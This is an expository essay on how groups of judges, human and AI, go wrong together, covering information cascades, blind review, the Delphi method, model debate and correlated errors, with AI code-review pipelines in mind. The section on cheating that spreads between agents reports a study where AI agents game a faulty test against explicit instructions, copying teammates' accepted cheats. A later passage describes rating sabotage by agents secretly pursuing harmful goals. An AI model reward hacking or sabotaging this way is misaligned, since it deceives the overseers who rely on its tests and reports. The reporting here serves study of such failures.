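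The coin-toss assumption somewhat raises the chance of a wrong cascade. If a reviewer in doubt always trusted its own evidence, two verdicts would match only when the evidence behind them matched, and the chance of a wrong cascade would fall to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%.

### The same judges, kept apart

Suppose instead that eleven reviewers each receive the same kind of evidence and vote without seeing one another, and that the majority decides. The panel is wrong if at least six of them are, which happens with probability

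Σ C(11, *j*) × 0.3^*j* × 0.7^(11−*j*), for *j* from 6 to 11, ≈ 7.8%.

Here C(11, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers out of eleven. The blind panel does better because every reviewer's evidence affects the count, whereas in a cascade most of it never affects a verdict. But the 7.8% holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent, and it would rise to 30% if all eleven erred on the same candidates.

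Reviewers in the sequence still benefit from looking at the earlier verdicts. Late reviewers are right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% if they had judged alone. The harm is to anyone who later takes the verdicts for ten separate opinions. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), compares the gain from seeing earlier decisions with the gain from seeing all the earlier evidence, which would eventually lead everyone to the truth. Seeing only the decisions always gives less than half the gain of seeing the evidence, and gives about 18% of it when a lone reviewer is right 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7).

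This suggests showing each reviewer the evidence along with the verdicts, instead of hiding the verdicts. AI sessions can easily pass on their full notes. According to the survey, however, wrong cascades still form and persist if each judge sees only the immediate predecessor's evidence. Full disclosure also depends on judges weighing evidence properly, and Brown and colleagues found AI judges dropping their own correct conclusions in favour of a confident note.

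The order of the reviewers also matters, because if the first is even slightly more reliable than the rest, all the others will defer to it. If the first reviewer is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, everyone copies the first and the whole panel is wrong 29% of the time, which is worse than when all were equal. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that, according to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from least to most senior. A pipeline that lets later reviewers see earlier verdicts should likewise put its strongest model last, although that model would then see everyone else's verdicts.

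Cascades are also easy to break. The third and the hundredth reviewer both lean towards endorsing by only 57% to 43%, so one new piece of public evidence can make later reviewers use their own judgement again. Asch's dissenter had a similar effect, but for a different reason. In the cascade model, a lone rejection matters because the others learn something new about the candidate from it, whereas a person under normative pressure only needs to see that somebody else has already disagreed with the group.

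### How far people follow others

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) tested the cascade model by asking students to guess which of two urns the experimenters had picked. One urn held two balls of one kind and one of another, and the other held the reverse, so a single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. Each student saw one private draw and heard the earlier guesses before announcing their own. Cascades formed in about 80% of the cases where they could have, as Fiore and Morone report in *Is playing alone in the darkness sufficient to prevent informational cascades?* This fits the informational route, since the students were using earlier guesses as evidence. It doesn't show that they reasoned as carefully as the model's judges, because with mirror-image urns a simple count for each urn gives the same answer as the full calculation.

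Later experiments found people less willing to follow others. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Georg Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments of this type. When participants would have done better to follow the others against their own evidence, they failed to do so more than half the time. On average they followed the others only when the odds against their own evidence exceeded 2 to 1, while a rational judge would need only slightly better than even odds. Jamison, Owens and Woroch (2017) likewise found that subjects gave more weight to their own evidence than to their peers' actions.

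This stubbornness should make groups more reliable. The third reviewer in the example above faces odds of 1.3 to 1. At those odds, the average participant in Weizsäcker's data would have stuck to their own evidence, and the fourth reviewer would have learned something from the third verdict. People may stick to their own evidence partly for others' benefit. In *Altruistic Observational Learning*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2016) ran two sequences of participants side by side and showed later participants the choices from only one. When the incentive to follow the crowd was moderately weak, participants whose choices were visible contradicted their own information less often than those whose choices were hidden.

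Once a run of agreement is long, though, people trust it too much. In *Fragility of information cascades*, an experiment that also asked participants what they believed, only 15% broke away after seeing five or more identical guesses. Their confidence rose with each additional guess, although in theory the later guesses in a cascade carry no information. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes models in which people mistake each copied decision for new evidence. Such a group can become nearly certain of something false, and its cascade lacks the fragility that makes a rational one easy to correct. A developer impressed by a long list of AI endorsements risks making the same mistake.

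### Making the first judges decide alone

The two 1992 papers that introduced cascades, by Bikhchandani and colleagues and by the economist Abhijit Banerjee, both suggested avoiding them by stopping some of the early judges from seeing the others' choices. Sgroi (2002) studied this proposal in detail in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*. A planner makes some people, whom Sgroi calls guinea pigs, decide early, so that their choices reflect their own information and everyone else can learn from them. Sgroi considers the policy from the standpoint of society and of a firm selling a product of uncertain quality, and explains some promotional offers as firms' attempts to apply it. The guinea pigs are the closest theoretical counterpart of cold-start reviewers.

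*A Simple Note on Informational Cascades* (Fiore and Morone, 2007) calculates how much it helps to have the first judges decide blind. With evidence that is right 75% of the time, a long sequence of judges ends in the correct cascade 80.8% of the time. If the first ten judge blind, the figure rises to 96.9%. The same calculation with evidence that is right 70% of the time gives the following results for a false candidate.

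| Reviewers at the start who judge blind | Chance that later reviewers settle on the wrong verdict | Chance that all of the first ten wrongly endorse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 14.9% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 11.6% | 0.07% |
| 8 | 9.2% | 0.007% |

The last column falls much faster than the middle one. With *k* ≥ 2 blind reviewers at the start, a unanimous mistake requires all *k* to be wrong, so its probability is 0.3^*k*. But a bare majority of them is enough to mislead the later reviewers. Blind review in this model is therefore much better at preventing unanimous error than error in general. These figures assume independent errors.

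People who judge blind are at a disadvantage because they give up information that would have helped them. Fiore and Morone found that in a group of ten, with evidence that is right 75% of the time, the group's average success was highest with four blind judges. A review pipeline has no reason to stop at four, because its reviewers lose nothing by being wrong. Only the final decision matters, and a person can base it on a count of ten blind verdicts.

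Fiore and Morone also tested the idea in a laboratory, where two groups of ten students played 20 paid rounds each. In one group, the first four players in each round decided blind. That group's decisions were right about 76% of the time, compared with 60% in the control group. Much of this difference may be luck, because the first player's private signal was right in 16 of the 20 rounds in the group with blind judges but in only 9 of 20 in the control group, when the expected number was 15. With only one small group on each side, the experiment adds little to the theory.

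### AI models that debate

In a common design, several AI models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared the majority answer before any exchange with the majority answer after two rounds of exchange. The initial majority answer is in effect that of a blind panel, so the comparison shows what the same models gain or lose by seeing one another's work.

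The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small models and now well out of date, in ten different groups of three. The questions came from tests of common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test, including all ten on common sense. In mathematics it helped more groups than it hurt. Many of the changes were about the size of the standard error, but some were large. The accuracy of two Mistrals and a Llama fell from 40% to 28% on general knowledge, and two Llamas and a Mistral lost between 7 and 8 points on each of the three tests.

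Models that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when neither of the other two models agreed with it, and less likely to when at least one did. This resembles Asch's finding about the dissenter, and Wynn and colleagues interpret it as social influence. But a rational judge would also doubt its answer more when two others disagree, so the pattern alone can't distinguish conformity from informational influence.

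On general knowledge, a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals scored 66% before debate and 59% after it, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 83%. Judges who gave one another's answers the right weight should not, on average, do worse than a majority vote on their first answers, so these models evidently gave too much weight to bad answers. One possible reason is that the prompt did not tell them how reliable the others were. A strong model that treats weaker peers as equals will defer to them too often, even if it is not sycophantic.

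Wynn and colleagues also told the models that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and nothing for agreement. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases it increased them. If the models had been conforming for the sake of agreement, the instruction should have reduced these changes, assuming that a promised payoff affects a language model's behavior. Overall, badly calibrated informational influence explains the results slightly better than conformity does.

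The blind answers also show that real models' errors can be far from independent, although the 7.8% figure assumes independence. A majority vote among three copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 75.6% on common sense, barely more than the 74.8% for a single copy. With independent errors, the majority would have been right at least 84% of the time.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of agreement. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments, AI agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty and rejected every correct solution. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit the test and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

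Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and three raised it to 100%. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models tested. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

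It is hard to call this an information cascade, because the agents' instructions already prohibited cheating, so they didn't need to learn from a teammate whether it was allowed. Vaid suggests that the accepted cheat may work as permission, by showing what the group tolerates, or may simply supply a method that passes the test. Changing the label while leaving the code the same had a large effect, which supports the first explanation. For example, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still high, which suggests that the method mattered too.

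This sort of permission is closer to conformity than to a cascade, but the group may not have been its main source. One sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, though they saw no teammate's work. Without the sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. That sentence also explains why the rate was as high as 44% in teams that had not yet seen a cheat. The agents seem to have been responding to what the system would accept, and a teammate's accepted cheat was very convincing evidence of that.

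Dissent helped here, as it did in Asch's experiments. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels on the submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One honest agent's warning in the team chat brought this down to 12, and a second warning to 2. Timing also mattered. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. A reviewer with doubts about a false candidate would presumably also do more good by raising them before the endorsements are recorded.

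Vaid also had an AI reviewer judge the submissions. It approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves. Vaid lists no comparison group with an empty record for this test, so it is unclear how many would have cheated anyway. Still, correctly marking a cheat as rejected evidently didn't make it safe to show to other agents.

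In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This influence did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule, but in another test it did carry over within a single conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This suggests that most of the influence did not pass through the notes, though these agents were writing code and reviewers may behave differently.

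## How the Delphi method separates judges and then gives them feedback

The Delphi method lets judges learn from one another while removing some of the pressure to agree. They answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. In most studies that compared them, Delphi panels were more accurate than meetings or plain averages. But panellists also move towards the summary even when it is false, and their agreement tends to grow faster than their accuracy. A cold-start reviewer goes through only the first round, so false summaries can't influence it, but it also doesn't see the other judges' reasons.

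### The procedure

A facilitator recruits a panel and sends every member the same questionnaire. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend five to twenty people whose knowledge covers different parts of the problem. In the classical version, panellists use the first questionnaire to suggest which issues matter, and the facilitator turns their suggestions into precise questions. Most studies start with the precise questions. Panellists answer alone, usually with a number, such as the year by which some event is as likely as not to have happened.

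Nobody on the panel learns who gave which answer. This makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to dominate, and it lets people change their minds without losing face.

The facilitator then summarises the answers, usually with the median and the two quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. In Helmer-Hirschberg's *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half must defend or reconsider it. The facilitator passes on these defences without names, and everyone answers again.

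That version uses four questionnaires. Other facilitators continue until the answers stop changing much between rounds, which can happen while people still disagree. Rowe and Wright think three rounds are generally enough, and they warn against adding more to force consensus on people who have good reasons to disagree. There is little evidence on how many rounds work best. They cite one study in which estimates improved up to the fourth round, and another in which accuracy improved up to the third and then fell.

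The group's answer is the mean or median of the final answers, with everyone weighted equally. Dalkey (1969) points out in *The Delphi Method* that the median is guaranteed to be at least as close to the truth as half of the answers are. If the true value lies above the median, no answer below the median can be closer. When the answers are verdicts, the median amounts to a majority vote, and this guarantee doesn't help if most of the panel is wrong.

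### An estimate that nobody could check

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer (listed as Helmer-Hirschberg on the 1967 paper) developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the US Air Force. In the early 1950s they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. Over five questionnaires, about a week apart, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

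RAND kept the results secret for a decade. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the exercise in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and gave the method's aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". The panel came close to a consensus, but nobody knows whether it was reliable, because there was no true figure to compare it with and a panel converging on a badly wrong number would have looked the same.

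### Tests on almanac questions

In 1968, Dalkey's team at RAND tested the method on questions whose answers the experimenters could look up, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The panellists, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked in groups of 11 to 30. They could make informed guesses but seldom knew the answer, and their guesses at the same quantity often differed by a factor of 10,000. Between rounds they saw the median and quartiles of the previous round's answers.

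After feedback, the group's median became more accurate on 89 of 220 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. None of the eleven groups had more losses than gains. Dalkey also tested whether people would have improved just by thinking again. A group that answered again a day later, without a summary, improved on 9 questions out of 20 and got worse on 9. A comparison group that received a summary improved on 8 and got worse on 5. The difference was small, but a second experiment found a difference in the same direction.

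Discussion did less well. Two groups of five graduate students each answered half of 20 questions in a meeting and the other half by questionnaire. The questionnaire answer was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the meeting's answer on 7, a difference that could easily be chance. In another test, after 23 people saw a summary, their median answer improved on 8 questions and got worse on 4. After they then talked in groups of two or three, the median improved on 9 questions and got worse on 8.

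Feedback increased agreement much more than accuracy. In the first round, the group's average error rose in proportion to the spread of the answers, so a wide spread was a useful warning. After feedback, the answers were closer together, but the error was larger than the same spread would have implied in the first round. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. Similarly, nine endorsements out of ten in a review pipeline deserve more trust if the reviewers gave them before any exchange.

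### Why the average moves

If everyone moved to the median, the median would not change. Dalkey found that the group improved largely because the people who kept their first answers had started out more accurate than the people who changed theirs. When the people who changed their answers moved towards the middle, the group's average moved closer to the answers of those who had not changed.

A little algebra shows how much depends on who stands firm. Suppose a share *h* of the panel keeps its answers, which average *F*, and the rest start with an average of *S*. The group's average is *G* = *hF* + (1 − *h*)*S*. If those who move close a fraction *c* of the gap between *S* and *G*, the new average is

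*G*′ = *G* + *c·h*(1 − *h*)(*F* − *S*).

The group's average always moves towards *F*, the firm members' average, whether or not that is closer to the true value. Suppose the true value is 100, 40% of the panel stands firm, and the rest move halfway to the group's average. If the firm members average 110 and the others 160, the group's average improves from 140 to 134. If the firm members average 160 and the others 110, it worsens from 130 to 136. In both cases the difference between the firm members' average and the others' shrinks from 50 to 40, so anyone tracking only agreement would see the same progress.

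Feedback should therefore help when the people who know more are the ones who keep their answers. This fits an experiment by Jolson and Rossow (1971), described by Rowe and Wright, in which separate panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on questions from outside them. AI reviewers that share a confident misunderstanding would be like the panels answering questions from outside their fields.

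### Delphi against averages and meetings

Rowe and Wright counted the published comparisons and found that Delphi was more accurate than an ordinary meeting in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in one. It was more accurate than a plain average of separate judgements in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They describe the advantage over meetings as substantial and the advantage over averages as smaller.

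The comparison with averages matters more for blind review, because an organiser who stops after the first round can only take a plain average. Delphi won twelve of the sixteen comparisons, which is a decent record, but that count doesn't show how large the gains were. Laboratory studies have also tended to use students and very brief feedback, often just an average, so they may understate what experts could do with a fuller exchange.

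There is also evidence that feedback contributes little. Rowe and Wright cite two studies that compared Delphi with panels who answered repeatedly without feedback. Feedback made no difference or did harm, which conflicts with Dalkey's result. Rowe and Wright attribute this to the poor quality of the feedback, since people who see only an average cannot tell whether they should move towards it.

### False summaries

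Two teams in the 1970s tested how far panellists would follow a summary by falsifying it. Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant used Delphi to collect opinions on the goals of the University of Virginia's school of education. When the panel gave one proposed goal a below-average rating in the first round, the organisers told panellists that the rating was high. The panel went on to rate the goal well above average. Cyphert and Gant concluded that the technique can mould opinion as well as collect it.

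Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer described their experiment on feedback in Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975). Panellists who were shown a false picture of the group's opinion also moved towards it, at least for a time.

Anonymity did not protect these people, because it hid who held an opinion but not how many supposedly held it. Both panels were judging how desirable various goals were, and people may give way more easily on such questions than on matters of fact. But AI judges have made the same mistake on factual questions, for example when Brown and colleagues told them that an expert had reached the opposite conclusion.

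A summary can mislead a panel even if nobody falsifies it. If most panellists make the same mistake in the first round, an honest facilitator will report a median that is wrong, and the other panellists will shift toward it just as they would toward a made-up one. In an AI pipeline, the facilitator may itself be a language model, which could omit a minority's argument or state it badly.

### Sackman's critique

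In *Delphi Assessment*, also a RAND publication, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and that nobody had validated it scientifically. Sackman judged it against professional standards for psychological tests and questionnaires and found fault with how organisers chose experts, wrote questions and interpreted results. Sackman attributed Delphi's consensus largely to group suggestion, did not consider it evidence of accuracy, and would have kept the method only for informal exploration.

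Two defenders of Delphi replied to Sackman in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor but objected that Sackman had confused bad applications with the method. Joseph Coates argued that Delphi was meant for questions on which nobody had good data or a tested theory, and that its value lay in the considerations it revealed.

Goldschmidt's reply answers the complaints about careless questionnaires but not the false-feedback results, since every Delphi study includes a summary of the group's answers. Coates's defence may be fair for long-range policy, where there is often nothing better than opinion. It doesn't apply to a suspected software flaw, which either exists or does not, so for review pipelines Sackman was right to ask about accuracy. The best answer to his question is Dalkey's finding that accuracy improved more often than it worsened. Sackman was also right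 that agreement proves little, and Dalkey's own data on convergence support him.

### What a cold-start reviewer misses

A cold-start reviewer gives the equivalent of a first-round Delphi answer and then stops. It sees no summary of the other reviews that could mislead it, and whoever reads the verdicts knows that none of them is a response to another. But if one of ten reviewers notices that a padding probe would decrypt to the wrong key, the other nine don't receive that finding.

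How much this loss matters depends on how the first round went. If nine reviewers endorse a false candidate and one rejects it for a good reason, that reason might persuade the nine in the second round, or the dissenter might switch after seeing the count. If the dissenter switches, feedback will have turned a split verdict, which should have prompted a closer look, into a unanimous error.

Ordinary Delphi offers almost no help if all ten endorse the candidate, as they did in the OpenSSL case. Nobody's answer lies outside the middle half, so the facilitator asks nobody for a defence, and the process ends because the answers are already stable. Delphi's later rounds spread knowledge that only some panellists have, but here no panellist had raised the objection.

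Changing the rules to collect reasons from every panellist might help a little. Rowe and Wright recommend this because people who give the same answer may have reached it in different ways. If ten reviewers endorsed a flaw, a person could then check whether they had ten separate grounds for believing in it or had all relied on the same step, which would be the one to test.

### Sharing reasons and withholding votes

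Organisers can share panellists' arguments without sharing how many people gave each answer. Rowe and Wright tested this in a 1996 experiment. Some panellists answered again without feedback, some saw the group's averages, and some saw the others' reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved most among those who saw the reasons. They changed their forecasts less often than the other two groups, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth. The other groups made larger changes that did not tend to improve their accuracy.

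Dalkey had found no benefit from sharing reasons, but those panels also saw the median and quartiles, and the panelists may have paid more attention to the numbers than to the arguments. Almanac questions also leave little to argue about. Reasons seem more likely to help with a claim about a software flaw, because another reviewer can check each step of the argument, though neither experiment tested this.

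Votes are harder to withhold when the judgement is yes or no, because an argument that a flaw isn't real reveals how its author voted. The facilitator can still hide how many reviewers voted each way by listing each distinct argument once, so that an argument nine reviewers gave looks no weightier than one that a single reviewer gave.

Other designs let panellists talk to each other. In the nominal group technique, they discuss their answers and then make a final judgement in private. Rowe and Wright list six comparisons of this technique with Delphi, of which two favoured the nominal group technique, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Hanea and colleagues described in 2017, is similar. Experts look into the question and make a private first estimate. The facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates,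 and the experts discuss their evidence and clear up differences in how they read the question. They then make a second private estimate, without having to agree, and the facilitator combines these estimates mathematically.

| Design | What judges learn of others' verdicts before their last one | What they learn of others' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-start review | Nothing | Nothing |
| Classical Delphi | An anonymous summary | Written defences of outlying answers |
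| Reasons only | Nothing directly | Written reasons |
| Nominal group technique | Whatever comes out in discussion | Spoken discussion |
| IDEA | The first estimates | Discussion of evidence and wording |

IDEA therefore has experts make their first estimates independently and their final ones privately, though they see one another's estimates in between. A review pipeline could adopt the same order with little extra work by storing every reviewer's initial verdict before sharing any arguments. The person in charge could then compare the initial and final verdicts to see which reviewers changed their verdicts and what they had read before doing so.

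### AI panels that exchange views

Researchers have run several of these designs with language models instead of people. The models usually agreed more after seeing the whole group's answers, but not when they passed their work along a chain. In one set of experiments, conversation also made the models more accurate, but only when they came from different developers.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models in each group, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged short chat messages for up to ten rounds, with instructions to try to reach a consensus. In most of the experiments, each model then gave another private answer. This design is closer to IDEA than to Delphi because the models chat with each other.

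In one task, models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from each of 14 photographs. Error was the squared difference between the base-10 logarithms of the estimate and the true number. It averaged 0.195 for the mean of a group's three separate answers and 0.164 for the figure the group agreed on, which means a typical estimate went from being off by a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. Models that saw only the others' numbers improved on their first answers but did worse than models that talked. This fits Rowe and Wright's result, although here the models that shared reasons also saw the numbers.

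Conversation also brought ratings of 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference closer to the human decisions. In forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup, the groups that talked beat the average of the separate forecasts on 31 of 44 events and were about as accurate as a betting market.

These gains disappeared when all three members of a group were copies of the same model. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested this on the jars and on some of the conference papers, and the copies' consensus was no better than the average of their separate answers in either case. So ten sessions of one model would probably gain little from a second Delphi round. In three of the four tasks, the best single model was more accurate than the mixed groups. But that model was Google's in two tasks and Anthropic's in the other, and an operator could not have known in advance which to pick.

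Wynn and colleagues had found that debate between models usually lowered accuracy, and their groups were often mixed too. One likely reason for the difference is that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues chose models of similar ability, so two weak models never outvoted a strong one. Most of their tasks also called for a number or a rating, where a compromise can be closer to the truth than any of the original answers. Reviewers who must endorse or reject a candidate cannot compromise in this way.

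The remaining task most resembles security review. The models read 50 records of AI agents at work and rated how suspicious each one was. In half of the records, the agent was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Discussion improved the group's ratings in 19 of the 25 sabotage cases. But the models had suspected hardly any of the harmless agents before talking, so the experiment can't show whether discussion would lead reviewers to drop a false alarm, which is what the OpenSSL reviewers needed. When the models rated the sabotage cases again in private, 417 of 447 ratings matched the group's agreed figure, so counting them as separate opinions would mean counting the same conversation three times.

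Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, followed individual claims as they passed between agents. Five agents, all running GPT-4o-mini, discussed 40 news cases under several sets of rules, including Delphi's. The researchers split the agents' writing into single claims and scored, from 0 to 1, how far the agents made the same claims and took the same view of them. In simplified versions of Delphi and two similar methods, all the agents repeatedly saw the group's pooled answers. Under these methods, the score rose from 0.361 after the separate first answers to 0.626 at the end, while the number of distinct claims fell by about a third. When the agents passed their work along a chain, the score fell from 0.362 to 0.286.

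Jiang and colleagues did not check whether the surviving claims were true, and they warn that convergence doesn't imply correctness. Their result suggests collecting objections after the first round, when a reviewer's unusual doubt is most likely to be on record because pooling hasn't yet removed it. Delphi's additional rules for the agents' behaviour reduced the narrowing. Agents averaged 14.9 distinct claims with the rules and 10.9 without them, but they also agreed less when the rules were used.

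*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 95% of the conclusions of six published expert consensus documents on health. Sackman's objection applies to this high agreement, since the model would have scored just as well by repeating the experts' mistakes.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) stays closest to the original procedure. It uses five sessions of one model, each with a different expert persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each session writes an estimate and its reasons, a mediator model summarises the answers and main arguments without attributing them, and the sessions then revise their estimates. To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz asked the panels to predict how AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity benchmarks, given the scores of other agents. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude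 Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean of the other agents' scores would have given errors of 12 to 20 points.

In this test, however, the panels answered only once. The good results therefore come from the first round, in which panelists answered separately, and can't show whether feedback would have improved the estimates or made them worse.

Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated studies in which human experts had estimated risks. In one study, on ransomware, different personas on the same model gave first answers that differed by 2.4 percentage points, and feedback cut this to 0.5. Answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Someone who saw only one model's second round would have thought the estimate far more certain than it was. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging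 uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

One question in the ransomware study was about the size of the ransom. According to the briefing sheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the second figure, but four of the five panellists on each model multiplied the two and started from $165,000. The two panels ran on models from different companies and never saw each other's answers, but both had read the same ambiguous sheet. Feedback did not correct the mistake. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human experts' median in every scenario.

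## Why judges who never communicate can still all be wrong

Judges who never communicate can still all be wrong if the same items mislead them, and this often happens with language models. In two recent measurements, a panel of nine models and a panel of thirty-two were each worth only about two independent votes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking several judges is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that each judge is right more than half the time and that the judges' errors are independent. Under those assumptions, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching 100% accuracy. For example, if each judge is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time in a panel of three and 2.6% in a panel of twenty-one.

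If each judge is wrong more than half the time, a large panel is almost certain to be wrong. Even a good judge who is right about 70% of all candidates may be wrong about most candidates of one kind. Adding more judges would then make the panel's verdicts on that kind worse.

The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy, because even blind judges may have had similar training or read the same misleading document.

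### How many independent judges a panel is worth

A standard way to measure the damage is to ask how many independent judges would be as good as the actual panel. Suppose that each of *n* judges is wrong on a share *q* of the items, and score each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Each judge's score then has variance *v* = *q*(1 − *q*). Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. The share of the panel that is wrong on an item then has variance

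(1/*n*²) × [*n·v* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ·v*] = *v* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*.

For *m* judges with independent errors, the variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

If the correlation *ρ* between judges is 0.3, ten judges are worth 2.7 independent ones and eighty are worth 3.2. A panel of any size is worth less than 1/*ρ*, or about 3.3. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, took the formula behind these figures from survey sampling and applied it to panels of language models.

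The effective number describes how much a panel's vote varies from item to item. It only roughly indicates how likely all the judges are to be wrong on the same item, because the same average correlation can come from many slightly tricky items or from a few that almost every judge gets wrong.

### Candidates that fool nearly everyone

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI reviewers existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked when they would.

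They imagined drawing programmers at random from a large population. For each input *x*, *θ*(*x*) is the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. On any one input, separately written programs fail independently, each with probability *θ*(*x*). But some inputs are harder than others, so the chance that all *n* programs fail on a random input is the average of *θ* to the power *n*:

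P(all *n* fail) = E[*θ*^*n*], which is at least (E[*θ*])^*n*.

The two sides are equal only if every input is equally hard. For two programs, the sides differ by exactly the variance of *θ*. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins don't affect each other, but they land the same way slightly more often than independent coins would because they share the condition.

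In a review pipeline, *θ* is the proportion of blind reviewers who would endorse a given false candidate. Suppose that each reviewer endorses 20% of false candidates. If all false candidates are equally deceptive, ten reviewers endorse one together with probability 0.2^10, or about once in ten million cases. Now suppose that 5% of false candidates are so deceptive that each reviewer endorses them 95% of the time. To keep the average at 20%, each reviewer must endorse the rest about 16% of the time. The chance of ten endorsements becomes

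0.05 × 0.95^10 + 0.95 × 0.16^10 ≈ 3%.

Unanimous error is now almost 300,000 times as common, although each reviewer is exactly as accurate as before and still sees nobody else's verdict. Anyone who audited the reviewers one at a time would find no difference between the two situations.

A majority vote doesn't solve the problem. With eleven of these reviewers, the majority wrongly endorses 5.4% of false candidates, compared with 1.2% if all candidates were equally deceptive. A panel of any size would still get almost all of the deceptive 5% wrong.

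The correlation between two reviewers' errors in this example is only about 0.19, which makes ten reviewers worth 3.75 independent ones. An estimate based on 3.75 reviewers puts the chance of unanimous error at 0.2^3.75, or 0.24%, about a twelfth of the true figure. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together, and it clearly doesn't describe how the reviewers in this example do.

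They had no data on how *θ* varies in practice, so they tried invented distributions. In one, the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000, and no more than 10% of programmers failed on any one input. Five versions voting together then failed about a hundred times less often than one version. Had their failures been independent, the improvement would have been more than 100,000-fold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen versions, when five would have been enough with independent failures. In another distribution, 60% of programmers failed on the same few inputs, and every added version made the system less reliable.

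### Twenty-seven separately written programs

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. An earlier experiment had exposed the ambiguities in the specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

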